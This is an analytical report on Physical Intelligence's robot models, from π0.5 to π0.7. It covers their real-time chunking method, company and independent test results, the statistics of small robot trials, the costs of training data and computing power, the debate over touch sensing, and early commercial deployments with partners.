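Physical Intelligence considers the training recipe more important than the architecture, according to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*. π0.7 supports this view. Its vision-language model is Google's Gemma 3, which rivals can also download, and its action expert is the same size as the one in π0.6. The company has also published its main methods in detail. A competitor could copy the design fairly quickly, but it would not have the recordings,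 the quality scores or the staff who know which mixtures of data work, and these make up most of the technical lead that an investor would be paying for.

### Moving while the model computes

All of these models take longer to compute a chunk than a robot takes to carry out one action. The simplest solution is for the robot to stop at the end of each chunk and wait for the next. This slows the robot down, and the pauses change how objects move, which puts the robot in situations unlike those in its training data. Unless the model computes the next chunk while the robot is still carrying out the current one, avoiding pauses would require the whole computation to fit between two actions, which *Real-Time Robot Execution with Masked Action Chunking* (2026) calls "practically unattainable."

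The robot can instead keep moving while the model computes the next chunk, but then the two chunks may not fit together. The old one may take the arm over an obstacle while the new one, based on a later image, takes it underneath. Switching between them would jerk the arm, and averaging them would send it into the obstacle.

Black and colleagues solved this in June 2025 with real-time chunking, which fills in a new chunk much as one might restore a damaged photograph from the part still intact. If the robot has 25 actions left from the old chunk when the model starts computing, and the delay lasts six actions, the robot will certainly carry out the next six. The program therefore fixes those six as the start of the new chunk, and the model fills in the rest so that the movement continues smoothly. At each flow-matching step, the program corrects the velocity to pull the new chunk toward the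 old one. The pull is strongest for the six fixed actions, fades over the next 19, and doesn't apply to the last 25, which are entirely new. The arm therefore keeps to its route over the obstacle but can still adjust to what the latest image shows.

The method needed no retraining, and it worked in tests even when the researchers added 200 milliseconds of delay. Averaging the chunks under the same conditions shook the robots so badly that their safety stops cut in. The correction added about 20 milliseconds of computing time per chunk. Other researchers were working on the same problem by early 2026. *Learning Native Continuation for Action Chunking Flow Policies* (2026), for example, describes training the model itself to continue from the previous chunk.

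Physical Intelligence also trains π0.7 with simulated delays of up to 12 actions, so the finished model can continue from a fixed beginning without any correction or the extra computing time it takes. With five flow-matching steps instead of ten and other optimizations, π0.7 needs between 38 and 127 milliseconds per chunk on one H100, depending on whether it uses memory and goal images.

This matters commercially because the API runs the models on computers that Physical Intelligence manages, so every set of camera images and every chunk has to cross the internet. A robot that carries out 50 actions a second takes 240 milliseconds to complete 12. In its slowest configuration, π0.7 would leave about 113 milliseconds of that for the round trip. A good internet connection completes the trip well within that time, but a factory's wireless network may sometimes take longer.

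## What tests show the models can and cannot do

By the time Bloomberg reported the talks in March 2026, Physical Intelligence had published tests of π0.5 in unfamiliar homes, of π\*0.6 making espresso, folding laundry and building boxes, and of a model based on π0.6 attempting chores that an outsider had chosen. π0.7 followed three weeks later. The company ran all these tests itself.

### Tidying unfamiliar homes

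Black and colleagues tested π0.5 in three real homes that were not in its training data. It controlled two-armed robots on wheels, which had to put dishes in a sink, items in a drawer and clothes in a laundry basket. The researchers averaged scores over 10 trials. Each score was roughly the percentage of steps completed, so a robot that put half the dishes in the sink got about 50%. They report that π0.5 succeeded consistently in every home, on tasks that mostly took two to five minutes. Because unfinished tasks earn partial credit, a robot can have a high average score and still often fail to finish.

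Physical Intelligence also tested how many locations a model must learn from to cope with a new one, training versions on household data from 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 and 104 locations. Every version saw the same number of distinct examples, so those trained on more locations had more variety but not more data. In mock kitchens and bedrooms that none of these versions had seen, performance generally rose with the number of locations. The 104-location version did about as well as a control version trained on data from the test rooms themselves.

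For these chores, working in an unfamiliar kitchen therefore made almost no difference. That matters commercially because nobody can record training data in every customer's home. But a version trained only on household data from the 104 locations, without the recordings of other robots or the web data, did much worse.

π0.5 still had trouble with unfamiliar drawer handles and with cabinets that were physically hard to open. Sometimes its own arm hid the spill it was supposed to wipe, and it was easily distracted when choosing its next subtask.

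### Espresso, laundry and boxes

The tests of π\*0.6 measured how well it could do a single job repeatedly. Amin and colleagues fine-tuned a separate version for each job and had it practice with Recap. An attempt counted as a success only if the robot finished within a time limit and human raters approved the result.

| Task | Time limit | Requirement | Success rate after practice | Change in successes per hour |
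|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-shirt or shorts | 200 seconds | Take from a basket, fold and stack | Over 90% | Up by half over two rounds of practice |
| Button-up shirt | 500 seconds | Fold and stack | Below 90% | More than doubled |
| Double espresso | 200 seconds | Complete every step without a serious mistake, such as a spill | Over 90% | More than doubled |
| Packaging box | 600 seconds | Turn a flat sheet into a finished box and stack it | About 90% for folding and for labeling | Doubled over two rounds |

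Practice also cut the failure rate roughly in half on the button-up shirt and the espresso, compared with a version that learned the tasks only from demonstrations. The box figures are for separate stages of the job. Robots failed more often at the last stage, placing the box on the stack, so the share of boxes that completed every stage was presumably lower. Most of the failures came from running out of time.

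The improvement took a lot of practice. For the T-shirts, four robots made 300 attempts in each round. For the boxes, each round had 600 attempts without help and 360 in which an operator could step in. Two rounds of box building came to 1,920 attempts, or at most 320 hours of robot time at the limit of ten minutes each. A factory that builds the same box all year can justify this much practice, but it is impractical for a household that wants fifty different chores done.

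In a narrower experiment, Amin and colleagues tried to stop the robot from folding a T-shirt with the collar face down. They used a single orange shirt, always laid flat on the table in a position that often led the earlier version to make this mistake. After two rounds of 600 attempts each, the robot folded the shirt correctly 97% of the time. Practice can evidently correct a known fault, at least when little else changes.

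The company also had one robot make espresso drinks for 13 hours and another fold laundry in an unfamiliar home for more than two hours without interruption. These runs are good evidence of endurance, but at a 90% success rate, one drink in ten would still fail, and a café would need someone nearby to deal with the failures.

### The Robot Olympics

A company that chooses its own tests can choose tasks that suit its robots. In December 2025 Physical Intelligence partly avoided this problem by attempting tasks set by the roboticist Benjie Holson, who had proposed a "Robot Olympics" of everyday chores that are easy for people and very hard for robots. The chores included fitting a key into a lock, scrubbing grease off a pan, turning a sock inside out and spreading peanut butter.

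Physical Intelligence said it had solved several of these tasks "by fine-tuning our latest model". The company called this a good test of general ability because somebody else had picked the chores. But it was a better test of how well the model adapts to new work than of what it could already do, since engineers first trained it further on those chores.

eWeek's *The Robot Olympics Put Household Chores to the Test* cautioned that success at such tasks can depend on the lighting, the position of an object or how wet a sponge is. Some failures had nothing to do with the model. The robot's gripper was too wide for the shirt-sleeve task, and no amount of training would have changed that.

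The same month, the company published research on training models with videos of people. According to eWeek, adding these videos during fine-tuning roughly doubled performance in situations that only the videos had covered. If this result holds more widely, some future training data could cost far less than data collected by teleoperation.

As of March 2026, public evidence showed that π0.5 could do simple chores in new places and that fine-tuned models could do difficult jobs fairly reliably. Physical Intelligence had not yet shown one model that did difficult jobs without fine-tuning, as a "ChatGPT for robots" would need to.

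### One model against the specialists

π0.7 came much closer. Ai and colleagues gave it the laundry, espresso and box tasks and compared it with the specialist versions of π\*0.6. The single model had similar success rates on all of them, and it completed more button-up shirts and boxes per hour than the specialists did.

Physical Intelligence also compared π0.7 with versions of π0.6 fine-tuned on demonstrations of six other jobs, and π0.7 closely matched these as well. Three of the jobs were slicing a zucchini, peeling vegetables and replacing a trash bag. The other three came from the Robot Olympics experiments, which were making a peanut butter sandwich, turning a shirt the right way out and driving through a self-closing door. π0.7 also matched or beat fine-tuned models on four tasks that require memory, such as putting exactly two scoops of coffee beans in a grinder.

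However, π0.7's training data included all of these tasks, along with the recordings of the π\*0.6 specialists practicing. When Ai and colleagues left out the recordings of earlier models at work, π0.7 did worse on all four of the laundry, espresso and box tests, especially in speed. Part of its skill had therefore come from the specialists. A customer no longer needs a separate model for each of these jobs, but somebody may still have to train a specialist first to reach the same standard on a new job.

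π0.7 was also better at following instructions. Ai and colleagues tested it in four kitchens and two bedrooms it had never seen, with 14 sequences of three to six instructions each, and it followed considerably more of them than π0.5 or π0.6 did. The older models could pick up a named object on a desk, but they did much worse when asked for "the fruit on the largest plate".

In another test, the researchers asked the robot to do the opposite of what its training data showed. It had learned to clear a table by putting trash in the bin and dishes in a tub, and they told it to put the dishes in the bin and the trash in the tub. They also told it to move food from a microwave to a fridge, when all its recordings showed food being moved from fridge to microwave. The older models struggled with both tasks. π0.7 did far better, although it needed generated goal images for the microwave task.

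### Folding shirts on an unfamiliar robot

Ai and colleagues tested whether π0.7 could apply a skill learned on one type of robot to another, which is called cross-embodiment transfer. Physical Intelligence had collected most of its folding data on a pair of small, light arms. In the test, π0.7 had to fold T-shirts with two UR5e arms, an industrial model that is longer, much heavier and harder to control precisely. The training data included other tasks on this robot, such as putting a pouch in a backpack, but no folding.

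The shirt started flat on the table, which is easier than pulling it out of a basket. The robot could earn one point for each of three folds and up to three more for the quality of the result, and only six points counted as a success. π0.7 succeeded in 80% of its attempts and earned 85.6% of the points. On the UR5e, the model lowered the gripper straight down, which suits the position of the larger arms, while operators of the smaller robot often tilt the gripper to hold the cloth against the table.

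For comparison, the researchers recruited ten of the company's most experienced teleoperators, who had spent an average of 375 hours controlling robots of all kinds. None had folded a shirt with the UR5e, and they had no chance to practice. In three attempts each, they succeeded 80.6% of the time and earned 90.9% of the points.

The 80.6% success rate is impossible with 30 attempts, because 24 successes would be 80.0% and 25 would be 83.3%. It would match 25 successes in 31 attempts, so there may have been an extra attempt. The discrepancy is too small to affect the comparison, but the figures should be consistent because people quote this result often.

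The comparison is limited because the human figure measures only people's first three tries with an awkward machine. They would probably have improved within an hour. The model scored 80% with the help of goal images, which need four extra data-center processors. Still, the experiment shows that a delicate skill can transfer between very different arms. A company could therefore record demonstrations on cheap, light robots and use the skill on heavy industrial ones, where recording is slow and expensive.

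The earlier π0.6 also did well at simpler jobs, such as packing a backpack or stacking plastic containers, on a robot that had no data for the task. π0.7 did better than π0.6 when the robots differed most or the task needed precise grasps.

### The air fryer

Compositional generalization means combining learned skills to do a task that was not in the training data. The company's main example is loading a sweet potato into an air fryer. Ai and colleagues did this in three ways, with very different results.

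When first told simply to load the sweet potato, the robot made a few false starts and then did part of the task, but it didn't finish.

Then a person coached the robot, telling it to grasp the handle, open the fryer, pick up the sweet potato, put it in and close the fryer. It did much better, and better still with goal images. π0.5 and π0.6 did very poorly under the same coaching because they could not follow the instructions well enough.

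After several coached sessions, the researchers used the coach's instructions to train a separate version of the model that chooses the subtasks. With this version in place of the coach, the robot did the task by itself about as well as it had with a person. Nobody had to teleoperate the arms, so teaching a robot a new job this way takes little human work. But the system had by then been trained on this job, so the final result does not show how well π0.7 handles tasks it was not trained on.

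The test also covered less than "cooking a sweet potato" suggests. The robot earned one point each for opening the fryer, picking up the sweet potato, putting it in and closing the fryer, but none for turning the fryer on.

Neither the text of Ai and colleagues' paper nor the company's announcement gives the widely repeated success rates for this task, which supposedly rose from 5% to 95%. The paper's air fryer charts show the share of points earned, not the share of attempts that fully succeeded. Ai and colleagues published no score for the unaided attempt, which would be the most obvious source of the 5%. The reported rise may compare unaided attempts with coached ones, which would make it a measure of how much a person's instructions help. Without a number of trials or a definition of success, it should not count as a test result.

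### New composition or recall?

Ai and colleagues searched the training data for anything that could have taught π0.7 about air fryers. They found two recordings of a robot closing one in a home, and some footage of a different kind of arm from DROID, a public collection of robot recordings. They said these episodes looked "quite different" from what their robot did.

The Decoder was less convinced after looking at the DROID video, which shows the arm opening an air fryer drawer and putting a bottle inside. Apart from the object, that is most of the sweet potato task. Together with the two recordings of closing a fryer, the training data covered every step except picking up a sweet potato. The Decoder compared the problem to data contamination in language models, where a test question also appears in the training text, so a correct answer may only be memorized.

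In the company's reply, Ai and colleagues accept that, with so much data, they cannot be certain which tasks are truly new, and that the model may be "remixing" skills from elsewhere. They argue that remixing is what compositional generalization means, and that it makes little difference to someone who just wants the job done.

π0.7's failure to load an air fryer unaided is evidence against pure recall, because a model that had memorized the task should have been able to do it when asked. π0.7 also had to carry out the steps with a different robot from the one in the DROID video. However, the same failure weakens the company's case, because in the coached attempts a person did much of the composing by choosing the steps and their order, while π0.7 supplied the individual movements.

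The reversed chores are better evidence. A robot that has only moved food from a fridge to a microwave will do the wrong thing if it copies that example when asked to do the reverse. π0.7 had to perform familiar actions, such as opening a door or setting down a plate, in an order the company had never recorded.

Ai and colleagues also retrained the model without the most varied 20% of its robot data, and compared it with a version that had lost a random 20%. The version without the varied data did clearly worse on short tasks for which the company had collected no recordings. This suggests that variety helps the model handle new tasks, though the varied data may also have contained more near-copies of the test tasks. Retraining π0.7 without the three sets of similar recordings would settle the air fryer dispute. The company has not published such an experiment, and retraining a large model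 to answer one question would be expensive.

For a customer, it matters how much a new task can differ from the training data before the model fails. As a rough guide, Ai and colleagues report success rates that are often above 90% on tasks the model has trained on and between 60% and 80% on new tasks or new combinations of task and robot. A robot that fails a quarter of the time on a new task is an impressive research result, but it needs more training before it can work unsupervised.

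### Tests by outsiders

Outside researchers have mostly tested π0 and π0.5, because Physical Intelligence has released both for anyone to download. These models are a generation or more behind the company's best, and the outside researchers' results are much lower than the company's own.

In 2025 a group at the University of Pennsylvania ran a version of π0 in its own laboratory, without fine-tuning it for the room or the objects. In more than 300 trials, the robot completed a little over 40% of each task on average. It usually did something sensible, but it often stopped partway, and its success depended on how the researchers worded the instruction.

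In RoboArena, a project across seven universities, testers choose their own tasks and scenes instead of following a fixed list. Each tester runs two models in the same scene without knowing which is which, then records which did better. After more than 600 such comparisons among seven models, a version of π0 ranked at or near the top. The blind comparisons make favoritism difficult, but Levine and other researchers with ties to Physical Intelligence helped create the project, so it is not fully independent. It also only ranks the models, so even the best of the seven may fail often.

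RoboChallenge tests every model on the same 30 tabletop tasks, using real robots that the organizers operate. After fine-tuning, π0.5 led the first results in late 2025, succeeding in about 43% of its attempts. In January 2026, a model from the Chinese company Spirit AI overtook it with about 50%.

The 2025 BEHAVIOR challenge tested entries on 50 long household chores in a simulated home. The winning team built its entry on Physical Intelligence's π0.5 model and earned only 26% of the available credit.

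Multiverse Computing has shrunk π0.5 by 60%, according to *Robotics & physical AI*, a news page from AIAIAI.FYI. The company, which has its own product to promote, reported that its version scored 30.8% on the MolmoSpaces benchmark, compared with 20.5% for the original. Compression alone rarely improves a model, so the smaller version probably had extra training that suited the test. Even so, the original's 20.5% is another low score for π0.5 outside Physical Intelligence's laboratory.

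The company's own results could still be right despite these tests, because its engineers know how to set up the cameras, choose the data and word the instructions, and some of the outside tests were harder or allowed no fine-tuning. But most customers will start out in a position closer to the Pennsylvania group's than to the company's. Independent tests of π0.7 would be far more useful to an investor than further tests of π0.5.

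### Why robot results are hard to compare

Robot tests are harder to reproduce than language model tests. Researchers on different continents can give two language models the same question, but a robot test depends on the room where it takes place, which can't be sent to another laboratory. A shinier table, a stiffer shirt or a camera mounted a few centimeters lower can change the result.

The tests also score robots differently. The Pennsylvania group's 40% measures partial progress, while RoboChallenge's 43% counts only complete successes, so the two figures are not directly comparable. For example, a robot that loaded the air fryer in all four attempts but never closed it would earn 75% of the points and have a success rate of zero. A robot that completed three attempts and did nothing in the fourth would also earn 75% of the points, but its success rate would be 75%.

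Finally, most robot tests are small. Suppose that a robot succeeds in 16 of 20 trials, or 80%. Its true success rate p is the share it would achieve over many thousands of trials under the same conditions. A standard way to estimate the range for p, called the Wilson interval, keeps every value that would make a result of 80% reasonably unsurprising:

|0.8 − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / 20)

The square root is the typical amount by which the result of 20 trials differs from p, and the factor 1.96 sets the confidence level at 95%. At p = 0.58, both sides are about 0.22, so 58% is the lower limit. The upper limit is 92%, so the robot's failure rate could be anywhere from about one in twelve to two in five.

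Comparing two models is even harder. If a second robot succeeds in 12 of 20 trials, the first appears to be 20 percentage points better. But the 95% interval for the difference runs from about 8 points worse to 48 points better, so the test hasn't shown which robot is better. The UR5e comparison has the same weakness. The operators made only about 30 attempts, so their true success rate could be anywhere from about 63% to 91%, and Ai and colleagues do not say how many attempts the model's 80% is based on. The model and the operators could be equally skilled, or either could be considerably better.

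Measuring an 80% success rate to within five percentage points either way would take about 250 trials. At five minutes each, that is more than 20 hours of robot time for one model on one task, and someone would have to reset the scene after every attempt. That margin would account only for chance variation under the same conditions. Ten trials in each of three homes provide much stronger evidence about performance in those homes than in a fourth.

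Customers often need success rates well above 90%, which are even harder to demonstrate. To be 95% confident that a robot succeeds at least 99% of the time, a tester would have to see about 300 successes in a row. Laboratories rarely run that many trials. A robot that packs orders all day can reach 300 attempts within hours. Physical Intelligence's chart of order packing at customers' sites includes 95% confidence intervals.

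## What the money pays for

Physical Intelligence had raised about $2.1 billion by the end of May 2026 without manufacturing any robots. The company does not publish accounts, so outsiders know little for certain about how it spends the money. TechCrunch, a technology news site, visited in January 2026 and reported that the company had about 80 staff, used robot arms costing about $3,500 each, and collected data in test kitchens and homes. Groom told TechCrunch that there is always more computing power to buy.

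Everything beyond that is inference, but the arms clearly account for little, since 200 of them would cost $0.7 million. Salaries cost more. At an assumed $500,000 a year each, including benefits, 80 people would cost $40 million a year, and the May round alone could pay them for 26 years. The headcount has probably grown since January and may exclude some of the operators who record training data, but even tripling it would not require billions.

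Computing power could cost far more. At an assumed $3 an hour for each data-center processor, renting 1,000 of them around the clock would cost about $26 million a year, and 10,000 would cost $263 million. The company has not said how many it uses. Research increases the number, because engineers testing whether a kind of data helps have to train the model once with it and once without it. The developer service also increases it, because Physical Intelligence does the computing for its customers. A robot using π0.7 with goal images can occupy five processors, which would cost $15 an hour at the same assumed price, although several robots could share the four that generate the images.

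### The price of a recorded hour

Data is the other expense that can grow almost without limit. Each hour of teleoperation takes at least an hour of a person's time. Robotics Center's *Why Cost Transparency Matters*, a vendor's price guide, puts operators' wages in San Francisco or New York at $30 to $50 an hour. It adds 30% to 40% for benefits, payroll tax and equipment, which brings the total to $39 to $70. Checking the recordings costs another $2.50 to $5 per operator-hour, based on the guide's figures. A pair of robot arms at $3,500 each would add only $3.50 an hour, even if they lasted just one working year of 2,000 hours.

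An assumed price of $50 per recorded hour is therefore reasonable, if a little low for San Francisco. At that price, 10,000 hours cost $0.5 million and $1 billion buys 20 million hours. Recording 20 million hours in one year would take 10,000 full-time operators.

Nobody knows how many hours of training data a general-purpose robot needs. The best-known yardstick comes from Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley. *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap" in Robotics* (Goldberg, 2025) estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view everything used to train a large vision-language model. The largest robot dataset Goldberg knew of held about one year of recordings. Goldberg cites a 2024 post by Kevin Black of Physical Intelligence, the first-named author of the π0 paper, for the 100,000-year figure, so the company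 has known about the problem for most of its existence.

A hundred thousand years is 876 million hours, which would cost about $44 billion at $50 an hour. That is roughly four times what the company was worth in May, and $1 billion would cover 2.3% of it. The true cost may be higher. Potter's understanding in *How to Train Your Robot* (2026) is that only a fraction of teleoperation data is useful for training. If half of it is useful, each useful hour costs $100.

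This yardstick is probably too demanding, because the company's models start with what they learned from the web. But closing even a tenth of the gap by teleoperation would cost $4.4 billion. The plan therefore has to depend on cheaper data and on skills that transfer between robots, so that nobody has to record every task on every machine.

A company collecting all 876 million hours for $1 billion could spend only $1.14 per hour, far below an American wage. At that price, most of the recordings would have to be by-products of work that someone else is already paying for.

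### Cheaper sources

Physical Intelligence already combines teleoperation data with several other kinds. Images and captions from the web cost very little, but they contain no robot movements. Robots practicing on their own can collect data for long hours, but under Recap a person still judges every attempt and sometimes steps in, so the saving depends on how many robots one person can supervise.

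Partners' robots could be the cheapest source of training data. When a robot folds laundry for a paying customer, the customer covers the cost of the machine and of the person who helps it. A thousand robots each working 2,000 hours a year would record 2 million hours, which would cost $100 million to collect by teleoperation. Much of that data would be repetitive, however. Goldberg gives this as one reason why little of the data from today's industrial robots is saved, because a general model would learn little from recordings of the same weld after the first few.

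Video of people working is much more varied than robot recordings and can be recorded without a robot. In *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models* (December 2025), Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues tested how much a robot model can learn from such video. People wearing cameras on their heads and wrists spent a total of 14 hours repeating four tasks. Software tracked their heads and hands and converted the motion into the kind of movement targets robots use. The researchers then fine-tuned π0.5 on equal parts of this video and robot recordings of the most similar task. In each test, the robot had to handle something shown only in the human video.

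| Task | Shown only in the human video | Score with robot data alone | Score with human video added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tidy a spice rack | The kitchen used for the test | 32% | 71% |
| Tidy a dresser | The home used for the test | 25% | 50% |
| Clear a table | New objects, such as kitchen tools | 53% | 63% |
| Put eggs in cartons | Sorting them by color | 57% | 78% |

The reported doubling comes mainly from the two tidying tasks. The egg result is still interesting because the robot recordings contained no sorting. The robot learned the sorting rule from people and carried it out with skills it had learned elsewhere.

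They then repeated the tests with versions of the model whose earlier robot training was more or less varied. Versions with none of that training, or only a quarter of the variety, gained nothing from the human video. On the dresser, the version with half the variety also did no better with the video, and may have done worse. Gains were clear at three quarters and above, and adding data from other types of robot increased them further. In the models with little robot training, the data from people and from robots formed separate clusters. With more varied training the clusters overlapped, which suggests that the model had begun to treat a hand and a gripper as versions of the same thing.

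For an investor, this is an argument for spending heavily on robot data early, since it makes cheaper data usable later and a competitor without it could not simply start with video. But robots can also learn from human demonstrations without a large robot dataset. Researchers at the University of Maryland reported a 92.5% average success rate on four tasks from 30 minutes of human demonstrations per task, according to UMIACS, the university's institute for advanced computer studies. Their system, HumanEgo, did 41% better than one trained on teleoperation data collected over the same amount of time. It relies on purpose-built training objectives, such as predicting how objects will move, rather than on scale, as Kareer and colleagues did.

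The test was also small, using fourteen hours of video in which participants repeated set tasks and kept their hands in view, much as a teleoperator would. Video of people going about ordinary work would cost far less per hour, but Kareer and colleagues say that learning from it needs more research.

How much a model learns from the video matters as much as the video's price. On the egg and dresser tasks, human video was nearly as useful as the same amount of data from the robot itself. On the table-clearing task, it was much less useful, about the same as recordings from a different robot. If an hour of video costs $20 and teaches a model half as much as an hour of teleoperation, then matching one hour of teleoperation costs $40, which is hardly a saving.

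Figure, a maker of humanoid robots, plans to spend $1 billion over a year paying people to film themselves doing chores, according to Koetsier (2026), in *Figure's Billion-Dollar Physical AI Bet Delivered A 6X Jump*. That is about as much as Physical Intelligence's May round. Chore success had risen sixfold one month into the program, but that could mean a rise from 2% to 12% or from 15% to 90%.

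### What more data buys

The largest published collection of physical recordings belongs to Generalist, another company that trains robot models. In November 2025, *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* reported 270,000 hours, with more than 10,000 added each week. By April 2026 the total had passed half a million hours, or about 57 years, as Generalist announced with its next model, GEN-1. The company has relied on wearable pincers that record people's movements as they work, according to *From folding boxes to fixing vacuums, GEN-1 robotics model hits 99% reliability* (2026).

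Even by teleoperation, matching today's largest dataset of half a million hours would cost only $25 million at the assumed price, or 2.4% of Physical Intelligence's May round. That does not explain the need for billions, so investors must be paying for a much larger dataset, the computing power to use it, or many years of research.

How much a larger dataset would help depends on the shape of the learning curve. Generalist found that a model's error at predicting the next movement, after fine-tuning for a given task, falls according to a power law:

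L(D) = (D_c / D)^α

L is the error, D is the number of recorded movement sequences in the general training data, D_c is a constant, and α sets how quickly the error falls. Doubling the data multiplies the error by 2^(−α). If α were 0.5, halving the error would take four times as much data. Starting from half a million hours, that means 2 million hours, or $100 million at $50 an hour. If α were 0.1, it would take 1,024 times as much data, or about $26 billion. Both values of α are invented, but they show how much an investor's view of the price should depend on α.

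The law also predicts errors in movement, not how often a robot fails at a task. A small error may not matter when a robot drops a shirt in a basket, but it may keep the robot from fitting a key in a lock. In blind tests on real robots, adding general training data did raise Generalist's success rates, to as high as 99% in some cases when the company also had plenty of data for the specific task.

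Generalist found that the quality and variety of data mattered more than its volume, which is consistent with Physical Intelligence's experiment in removing the most varied recordings from π0.7's training. Generalist also found that its models with 1 billion parameters stopped benefiting from extra data, while those with 6 or 7 billion continued to improve. A company that buys more data therefore also has to buy more computing power to train and run a larger model.

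Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners*, from August 2026, describes what such spending can achieve. After more than eight months of continuous general training, the model averaged a 59% success rate on ten new tasks, with one demonstration of a few seconds for each. With five minutes of recordings per task and ten small training updates, it reached 83%. The tasks were short and simple, such as opening a jar, and the company ran the tests itself. Five minutes of recording costs about $4 at $50 an hour. If the result extends to harder jobs, almost all of the expense will be in building the general model rather than adapting it to each job. That is the kind of business Physical Intelligence is trying to build.

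### Engineering or scale

Goldberg doubts that investors will wait long enough for this. The largest dataset had taken a bit under a year to collect, and at that pace it would take 100,000 years to give a robot as much data as a chatbot has. Generalist has since collected data much faster. At its rate of 10,000 hours a week, the same total would take about 1,700 years. If that rate doubled every year, it would take about eleven years, which is still long enough for a company to use up several rounds of funding.

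Goldberg does not expect other data to fill the gap soon. YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, but recovering precise finger movements from flat images is very difficult. Simulation works well for robots that walk or fly, but badly for handling objects, because handling depends on tiny changes in friction and contact. An error of less than a millimeter can make a robot drop a glass of water.

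Goldberg's alternative is to put robots to work now, using conventional engineering wherever learning is not yet reliable. Engineers can build modules for planning paths, locating objects and controlling motors, then test and repair each one separately. The robots earn money and record data as they work, and the data gradually improves the learned parts. Ambi Robotics, which Goldberg co-founded, has sorted more than 100 million packages this way and collected 22 years of robot data in four years. Goldberg has a commercial interest in this argument, but the data exists, and customers paid for the work that produced it.

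Researchers who favor scaling reply with computer scientist Rich Sutton's "bitter lesson", that general methods able to use more data and computing power eventually beat methods built on human knowledge of a problem. In *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, Vedder expects this to happen in robotics as it did in language models. Vedder's best evidence is OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which learned from first-person human video and teleoperation during its general training and can control robots on basic tasks without further training. In *Training General Robots for Any Task*, a podcast by Sequoia Capital, an investor in Physical Intelligence, the company's Hausman and Tobi Springenberg also argue that intelligence, not hardware, has held robots back, and that more varied data and larger models will fix this.

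The two sides agree more than they seem to. Goldberg accepts the bitter lesson and disputes only the timing. Vedder calls the field "science rich and data poor" and thinks that imitating people will not be enough, however much data companies collect, but Generalist says robotics is no longer limited by data. The two sides disagree most about simulation. Vedder is confident that robots will practice mostly in simulated copies of real scenes, where an attempt takes only computing time. If that works, the $44 billion estimate will no longer matter, and much of the money should go to processors instead of operators.

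π0.5 had no separate path planner or collision detector, so Physical Intelligence has rejected Goldberg's modules, but its arrangement with partners is very close to his plan for learning from working robots. However, robots have to be reliable enough to employ before they can record much data. Ambi reached that point with conventional engineering, whereas Physical Intelligence's partners keep people on hand to help, which costs money for every hour a robot works.

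### What cameras miss

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist whose companies have built robots including the Roomba vacuum cleaner, thinks much of the industry is collecting the wrong data. In his September 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, he argues that human dexterity depends on touch, which video does not record. Learning from huge datasets worked for speech, images and text because people had already spent decades, or millennia in the case of writing, finding ways to store and transmit them, but no comparable technology exists for touch.

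Brooks describes an experiment in which a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. After researchers numbed her fingertips, the same task took four times as long. She could still see the match and feel the forces in her muscles, but she fumbled repeatedly.

The human-video study has this gap. Kareer and colleagues could not reliably tell from the video how far a hand was open, so they left gripping out of the human data and the model learned it from robot recordings alone. Teleoperation is only partly better, because operators often cannot feel what the robot is touching. Potter notes that their demonstrations of delicate work may therefore not be very good either.

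Physical Intelligence's results are still better than Brooks's essay suggests. He used the Robot Olympics to illustrate what robots could not do, and three months later the company had completed several of the events. Its models also make espresso and fold laundry without a humanlike sense of touch. But Brooks was writing about humanoids that would replace people at any manual job, not two-fingered grippers, and he agrees that folding laundry needs little touch. The match experiment may be the best guide to both sets of results. With numb fingertips, the woman still lit the match, but slowly and after many failed attempts. A robot without touch may likewise manage a surprising range of tasks and still be too slow or unreliable to employ.

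Lute, a startup founded in Warsaw in January 2026, has offered a more direct challenge. It reported in November that its first model, Lute-0, handled vegetables successfully 76% of the time, compared with 22% for π0.5, and soft snacks 98% of the time, compared with 70%. Dina (2026) notes in *Lute's CEO calls touch 'the missing signal' as it raises $20M* that Lute ran these tests itself and that no independent ones have appeared.

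These results are weak evidence about touch. The article's headline material calls Lute-0 "touch-trained", but according to its description of the model, Lute-0 learns from video how a scene changes and is the first of a family that Lute plans to train on touch as well. Lute-0's advantage may therefore come from a different design, or from training that suited a shop's vegetables. π0.5 was also 19 months old by then, and Physical Intelligence had replaced it several times. A fair test would be to train the same model with and without the touch data, keeping everything else the same.

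Lute's result may do more to weaken the case for spending on data. One of its investors says Lute-0 used about a twentieth of π0.5's general training data, and another says about a tenth. If a model can beat π0.5 by that much with so little data, good design can replace a lot of recording, at least for a narrow set of jobs.

Touch would also change the value of the existing recordings. Lute has built small, soft sensors into a portable rig that can collect touch data anywhere, and a Zurich company, Enact, raised $30 million in October 2026 to do the same. If they are right about touch, Physical Intelligence could add sensors to its robots fairly cheaply, but it could not add touch to the hours it has already recorded. It would have to pay for new recordings to teach a model about the moment of contact, though the old ones would still teach it where to reach and what to do next.

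## Customers, the developer service and revenue

In January 2026 Groom told TechCrunch that he gives investors no timetable for commercialization. In a podcast recorded around the end of 2025, Hausman told Sequoia Capital that the founders had expected it to take about five years for a robot running their models to do something valuable in a commercial setting, but that it had happened about two months before the recording. He added that use in homes, and in jobs where a failure could be catastrophic, might have to come later.

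The company then moved toward sales. In February 2026 it published accounts in which two partners, Weave and Ultra, described how its models performed at their customers' sites. In October it opened a trial service to outside developers.

### Folding laundry and packing orders

Weave's robots fold clothes at a San Francisco laundromat, and remote staff step in when a fold goes wrong. In its account for Physical Intelligence, Weave compared two versions of π0.6, both fine-tuned for its robots. One had also seen Weave's data during its general training. That version had 42% fewer missed grasps and needed 50% fewer human interventions. (Weave counted a miss only when the robot failed at least twice in a row.)

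Weave showed the underlying numbers only in a chart whose scale stops at 20 interventions per full load of laundry. If the taller bar nearly fills the chart, as is usual, the count fell from between 15 and 20 to between 8 and 10. That is a large improvement, but 8 to 10 interventions is still a lot for one load.

One of Ultra's robots packed online orders at a customer's warehouse for a full shift at 96.4% autonomy. Ultra also reported that π0.6 followed instructions more closely than earlier models. Ultra divides each job into small subtasks, so a robot that follows instructions reliably can fit more customers' procedures.

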